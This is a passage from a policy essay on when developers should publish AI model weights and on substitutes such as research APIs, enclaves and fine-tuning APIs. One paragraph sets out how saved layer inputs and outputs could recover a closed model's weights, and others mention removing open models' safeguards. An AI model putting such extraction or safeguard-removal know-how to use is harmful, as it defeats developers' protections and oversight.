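In the first two rows, somebody else's release opens the period of exposure, so the developer cannot close it by waiting. In the last row, the developer's decision matters. If repairs took 14 months instead of nine, publishing at month 12 would expose people for two months, and waiting until month 15 would avoid this.

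A fixed schedule like Musk's six months is therefore a poor safety rule, because the developer commits to a date before it knows how long others will take to match its model. It would do better to commit to a condition, such as publishing the weights three months after an open model has matched its own on every test of dangerous capabilities.

"Every" is important because publishing a model's weights releases all of its abilities at once. Open models might match an old flagship's coding after three months, its hacking after seven and its virology knowledge after 18. Publishing at month 12 would then add little risk in coding and hacking but give up six months of protection in virology. An API provider can open one subject and keep another closed, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a developer that publishes weights can't reliably do this.

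### If everyone waits for everyone else

Developers can use each other's releases as excuses. For example, company B might publish a model's weights because company A is about to publish an equally capable model, and A then publishes because B's model is already available. Each release looks harmless given the other, but together they make the capability public.

Small increases in risk also add up. If each new open model raises attackers' success rate by 5% relative to the best open model before it, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though each developer could truthfully have called its marginal risk small. To address this, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2026, would make the trend easier to see.

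If every developer followed a stricter version of the rule and waited until someone else had published an equal model, nobody would publish the first one. The rule leads to open release only because some developers don't follow it, so the least cautious company able to build such a model determines when release happens.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the intelligence-sharing countries that nobody can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious people any longer. That is probably right over a year or two, but a restriction is still worthwhile if it gives companies six months to fix their worst flaws before those abilities become public.

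These objections weaken the marginal risk argument less than they seem to. If an equal model really is available, a developer protects nobody by keeping its old weights private. The argument's weak point is that the developer usually decides for itself whether the other model is equal.

### Cheaper access, slower defences

When an open-weight model first matches a closed one, not everyone gains its abilities at once. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so less skilled people don't have to remove them themselves.

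Running costs then keep falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Open models can also be cheap to rent. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

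In the example, the ability might reach organised criminals at month 6 and a teenager with a gaming computer at month 12 or later. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore compare its model with existing open models on size and running cost as well as ability. Releasing an old flagship model that needs a rack of chips would probably add little risk at month 12. Releasing a small model with the same abilities could add much more, even if a huge open equivalent had been available for months.

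AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed systems. Defenders without that access benefit much less. A hospital, for example, can install updates and improve its basic security, but it may have to wait for suppliers to find and fix the flaws in its equipment.

Seven months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, about seven in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch. Seven months is also AISI's highest estimate of the lag. Volunteers' projects, at least, seem to need more time to patch flaws than a restriction is likely to give them.

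Some defences also require developers to work faster permanently. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Browser makers have to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, and keep it short, because clearing a backlog of old flaws doesn't prevent these exploits.

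Defences against biological misuse may be slower still. Tse and colleagues count compulsory checks on DNA orders as one part of a society's resilience. A law requiring every supplier to check its orders could easily take longer than seven months.

Open weights can speed up some of this work, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems without sending their code to anyone. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them. Such models may not be safe as published. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

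### When should a developer publish?

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Stage the release, restrict it to vetted users or offer an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber attacks | Suspend or postpone the release |

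To choose a zone, a developer considers what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, who could use it, and where. The developer weighs these against how much harm society can absorb at the time. An unchanged model could therefore move from yellow to green if defences improved, which is the main reason a delay might help.

One of the most useful recommendations for a retired flagship model is to test it again when the method of release changes. The developer's original tests may have covered the model with server-side filters. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to measure what someone could get from the model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or combining it with other models.

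The framework also bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model above the frontier needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one level with it needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only light checks. This saves effort on harmless models, but because the frontier moves, a model that needed an audit in January might need only light checks by December, even though it would be just as good at hacking. Lighter checks are justified if defences have improved or equally capable open models have spread, but the passing of time alone doesn't guarantee either. The red lines are meant to catch models that are dangerous regardless of where the frontier is.

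Tse and colleagues give no minimum delay and no figure for how much added risk is acceptable. They acknowledge that two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach different decisions.

Their main example is GLM-5.3, a model built and released by Z.ai, which co-authored the framework. They write that Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, posted two weeks before the weights came out.

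## Do these arrangements deliver the benefits of open weights?

When a developer withholds a model's weights, people who would have used them harmlessly lose out too. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers could make up much of this loss in less risky ways. The paper divides the benefits of openness into outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI, and suggests substitutes for each. For scrutiny, auditors could get privileged access to a model, and members of the public could earn rewards for reporting safety failures. For progress, researchers could use special APIs, and businesses could write plugins that connect a hosted model to other services. For wider control, citizens' assemblies and regulators could influence how companies develop and release their models.

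People can also benefit from a system without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery model that could also design toxins. Everyone could have the medicines even if only a few trusted people could run the model.

They make this argument only for highly capable models that might cause extreme harm, and they admit that the substitutes may not cover every loss. But the substitutes only have to be good enough that the remaining loss matters less than the harm a release could cause. How close they come to matching open weights varies greatly from one benefit to another.

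### Reproducible science

Scientists can't properly repeat an experiment if the model they need has changed or disappeared. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting its programming model Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and suggested the true number was higher. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for a limited, unspecified period.

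*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

Providers can prevent unexpected model changes by selling dated versions that they promise not to alter, but researchers don't always use them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider could redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

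Providers also retire dated versions. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 5,242 biomedical papers whose abstracts named one of the 50 most used models. They counted each model in each paper as a separate use. Closed commercial models made up 77.7% of these uses and open-weight models 12.2%. In 42% of uses, the model was already retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

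Sometimes the model disappears much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight hosted models it studied went offline a month after the measurements, so nobody can rerun the study as designed.

Closed models are not to blame for most failed replications, however. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to have published everything necessary. Only five had complete, working materials. The team partly reproduced two of those and failed to reproduce the other three. Retired models were a problem in five of the 18 studies, but six had missing files, six had software version problems and five had faulty code.

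Even a clear failure to replicate a result can be hard to explain. One of the original studies reported that 79.9% of its translations from Python into other programming languages worked. Angermeir and colleagues got about 50%, but the study hadn't recorded which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to choose one. With the original weights, they could at least have ruled out a change in the model.

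Open weights guarantee a stable model only to people who control the copy they use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes that the hosts had not disclosed, 34 of them in open-weight models. This doesn't prove that closed models change less often, because the method needs token probabilities, which only some services provide. But a scientist who rents an open model from a hosting company can face undisclosed changes, just like one who uses a closed API.

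Outsiders can now detect such changes more cheaply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give two different answers. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each answer, so a few short requests can reveal the change. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and its developers tried it on 131 hosted models. Detecting a change doesn't give researchers access to the earlier version, however.

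The closest substitute for an archived copy would be a hosted version that stays available for many years. This requires keeping the weights, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic has pledged to do so for every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still withdraws most models about a year after release, because the cost of keeping them online rises roughly in line with their number. It acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retirement limits research. Opus 3 stayed available as an exception after its retirement in January 2026, but Anthropic made no such promise for later models.

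A provider could reduce the cost of keeping retired models available by loading each one for one week a year and running researchers' saved experiments together. This would be slow, but good enough for checking an old result. Publishing the weights after retirement would work better for models that are safe to publish. Neither would let scientists repeat the model's training, which also requires the data and code.

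### Studying internals

Universities depend heavily on models that companies have already trained. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic laboratories built about 65% of the most computationally demanding models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Published models can attract a lot of research. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 BERT or its close relatives featured in 65 papers at a single conference.

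Having the right to download a model doesn't help a laboratory that can't run it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way around this for open-weight models. NNsight is a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that keeps large models loaded and ready. Together they work as follows:

1. A researcher writes code that specifies which values inside the model to read or change.
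2. Instead of running the code immediately, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", which records each operation and where it connects to the model's own computation.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that the code asked to save.

The graph can't contain loops. For example, a researcher can't use a late layer's output to change an earlier layer that the output depends on within a single run.

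In one demonstration, a few lines of code increase the activation of three neurons in a version of Llama 3.1. This makes the model reverse the meaning of its output, so that it produces "lie" instead of "truth". A researcher could run the same experiment on a much larger model without owning the hardware.

On NDIF, many researchers can also share one loaded copy of a model. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, so ten groups each loading their own copy would need about ten terabytes.

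In 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that a lack of access to the largest models was not holding back research on model internals, because the methods couldn't yet handle models that large. NDIF provides evidence both for and against this claim. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found some support for it in 184 interpretability papers. Open weights alone had not brought most researchers to the best models, since 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard exam-style test, even after more capable open models became available.

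But NDIF also shows that much of the obstacle was engineering, which a shared service can provide. Access to the weights matters more once researchers have such a service, so the 2023 claim is out of date.

No leading closed developer is known to offer anything like NDIF to outside researchers in general. METR's access at Anthropic covers only six people. The most obvious reason for the gap is that closed developers want to keep their weights secret. NDIF has no weights to protect, since anyone can download the models it runs. The same access to a closed model would let a user copy the weights piece by piece.

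Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to give an output *y* = *Wx*. If each *x* has 8,000 numbers, a researcher could save one layer's inputs and outputs for 8,000 sufficiently varied tokens. With the inputs side by side in a table *X* and the outputs in a table *Y*, *Y* = *WX*, so the researcher can calculate the weights as *W* = *YX*⁻¹. Eight prompts of 1,000 tokens might be enough to recover that layer, apart from rounding errors.

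A closed developer would therefore have to limit what researchers can export, as with enclaves. For example, it could let them save the activations from a few layers, but not both the inputs and outputs of the same layer. These limits would rule out some experiments but still allow many useful ones.

Speed is another likely reason, because tools for studying a model's internals slow it down. Running a separate copy for this research would spare customers the delay, but the copy would occupy expensive chips and earn little money. Remote study of closed models is still possible despite these problems, but developers have so far had little reason to pay for it.

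### Adaptation by fine-tuning

A fine-tuning API comes closest to replacing open weights for a business that wants a model to learn its products or writing style. The customer doesn't need chips or specialist staff, and the provider can watch for dangerous training data.

The provider also decides how customers can change the model. Seger and colleagues note that it may limit the amount, content or format of training, either for safety or to protect its business. Customers can't combine the modified model with another developer's model or publish it for others to improve. Even if the provider gave them a file of the changes to the weights, they couldn't use it without the original model. When the provider retires that model, customers have to start again with another.

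The freedom to adapt and share a model matters most for people whom large companies serve badly. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights make it easier to adapt models to languages with little training data, or to specialist work that a commercial developer might ignore. One group can publish a version for its language, and another can improve it without asking permission.

There is good evidence that companies want to customise models, but much less about how well fine-tuning APIs meet that demand. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. A fine-tuning API could probably do similar work, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches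 fairly on quality and cost.

### Private and offline use

Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so it can use them without sending its customers' messages to Alibaba. An API provider can promise not to keep data or can let customers store it themselves, but the request still has to reach a computer running the model. If the provider controls that computer, the customer has to trust the provider.

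A sealed copy in a secure enclave comes closest to allowing private use of a closed model, but physical attacks still make it risky for the developer.

No form of structured access can adequately replace open weights for offline use. A developer could issue a licence that lets a sealed model run without a connection for a month. That might suit a ship or a remote clinic, but the developer couldn't monitor or stop use during that month. Extending the licence would make the arrangement more like an ordinary download.

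Privacy also reduces safety, because hiding prompts benefits criminals as well as hospitals. Structured access can't offer hospitals complete privacy without a reliable way to exclude criminals first.

### Low cost and competition

Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared prices on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. In summer 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open models. Up to 19 companies hosted the same open model.

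Offering a closed model through several companies doesn't create the same price competition. OpenRouter listed five suppliers of Claude Sonnet 4, and all of them charged the same price.

Closed models processed about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, though open models scored about 90% as high on leading tests and typically caught up within three to six months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but people still used GPT-4.1 far more.

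Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week, they looked for open models that were cheaper than a closed model people were using and scored higher on a test, then calculated the cost if everyone had switched. Spending would have fallen by a median of 70.6%. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, that is a saving of $24.8 billion.

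The estimate depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that OpenRouter's customers are typical, which they may not be, since it handles at most about 1% of the market. The second is that customers care only about price and test scores, although they may also care about reliability, trust or the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue accept this and describe the figure as the value people implicitly place on such things, so it should not be read as $24.8 billion of waste.

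Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market. This suggests that competition between closed developers can provide some of the benefit, because they sell cheap models too. But Nagle and Yue assumed that closed models' prices would stay the same, and they think cheap open models probably help to keep those prices down.

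Open models have since become much more popular on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a recent snapshot in which they processed 69.1% of the tokens. At the average prices from summer 2025, that share would bring in only about 22% of revenue.

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In a November 2026 report, they concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the models' developers anything, so sales figures would miss most of this use.

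Investigators chose the three companies, so the sample can't show how common the practice is. The chairs also want the government to restrict Chinese models and support American ones. But the companies' own accounts are still good evidence that these models do useful work at a large scale.

The low prices may not last. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. Developers therefore need a longer-term reason to publish. The House report says that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Customers can keep the copies they have, but they can't assume the next model will be as cheap.

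A delayed open release can bring similar competition to older models. Gated downloads usually can't, because the developer chooses the recipients and often forbids commercial use.

### Independence from a supplier

Anyone who has a copy of the weights can keep running the model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order. Fable's users could not do this when Anthropic shut the model down in June 2026.

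Open weights don't make it easy to change models, though. DoorDash told the House investigators it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. The chairs compare this with telecommunications equipment from Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is fair about the difficulty of switching, but a supplier can't turn off a model that runs entirely on DoorDash's own servers. DoorDash would depend on the developer mainly for newer versions.

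Customers of closed models can reduce their dependence by using two providers and regularly testing the second. Developers could also promise long notice before retiring a model, or leave a copy of the weights with a trusted third party that would run it if the company failed. These measures protect better against business problems than against government orders, which can also cover the second provider or the third party. Among the restricted arrangements, only a gated download gives the user a working copy that the developer can't switch off. The licence may still end, which matters more to a user who needs legal permission to operate than to one facing a technical shutdown.

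### What structured access can't do, and what developers don't offer

Some of these losses, such as the loss of complete privacy and permanent access, follow directly from the developer's control. Competing hosts also can't sell a model more cheaply if they need the developer's permission and have to charge the developer's price.

Developers could avoid other losses without giving up control. They could offer the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed, keep retired models available for occasional experiments, let researchers study models' internals through approved tools, and tell users whenever the model behind a name changes.

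All of this takes resources, and letting researchers study a model's internals carries a real risk of leaks. But the technical obstacles are much smaller than those to offline use. In 2023, Seger and colleagues presented research APIs as a promising substitute for open weights. Three years later, a few chosen evaluators have much better access, while most researchers still use ordinary products. Seger and colleagues were probably right that developers could provide this kind of access, but that doesn't mean developers will do so without pressure or payment.

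The substitutes that Seger and colleagues propose also have a weakness that better products can't remove. People can use open weights to try an idea that the developer finds pointless, embarrassing or commercially threatening, but with a plugin or a research API, somebody has to allow it. Seger and colleagues themselves warn of "independence by permissions", in which academics can work freely but only on questions that their access allows. Letting an independent board choose the projects would help, but the board would still have to recognise a good idea before anyone had tried it.

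Open weights have limits too, since downloading a model doesn't give a small country the money to train the next one, or its citizens a vote on how companies use AI. Seger and colleagues are right that regulation and public participation would do more to provide that kind of control.

Where the substitutes fall short, customers may turn to another developer's open weights. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes American companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. An American developer that keeps its weights closed has no control over the Chinese model a customer downloads instead.

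The table compares how much of each benefit the main arrangements can provide. An asterisk marks thin evidence, such as a small trial or an argument that nobody has tested on a leading model.

| Benefit | Ordinary API | Researcher access | Sealed copy in an enclave | Gated download | Delayed open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible science | Partial, until the version retires | Good if old versions stay available* | Partial, until the developer ends access* | Good, but only for approved recipients | Good after the delay |
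| Study of internals | Very little | Potentially good, with limits on exports* | Only with approved tools* | Full for recipients | Full, but on an older model |
| Fine-tuning | Partial, where the provider offers it* | Partial* | Only if the software allows it* | Full, within the licence | Full, within the licence |
| Private and offline use | Some privacy by contract; no offline use | Little | Good privacy; little offline use* | Full for recipients | Full after the delay |
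| Low cost and competition | Some, between rival developers | Subsidies for a few | Probably little* | Usually little | Good for older models* |
| Independence from a supplier | Very little | Very little | Very little | A lasting copy, but no right to newer ones | A lasting copy, but no right to newer ones |
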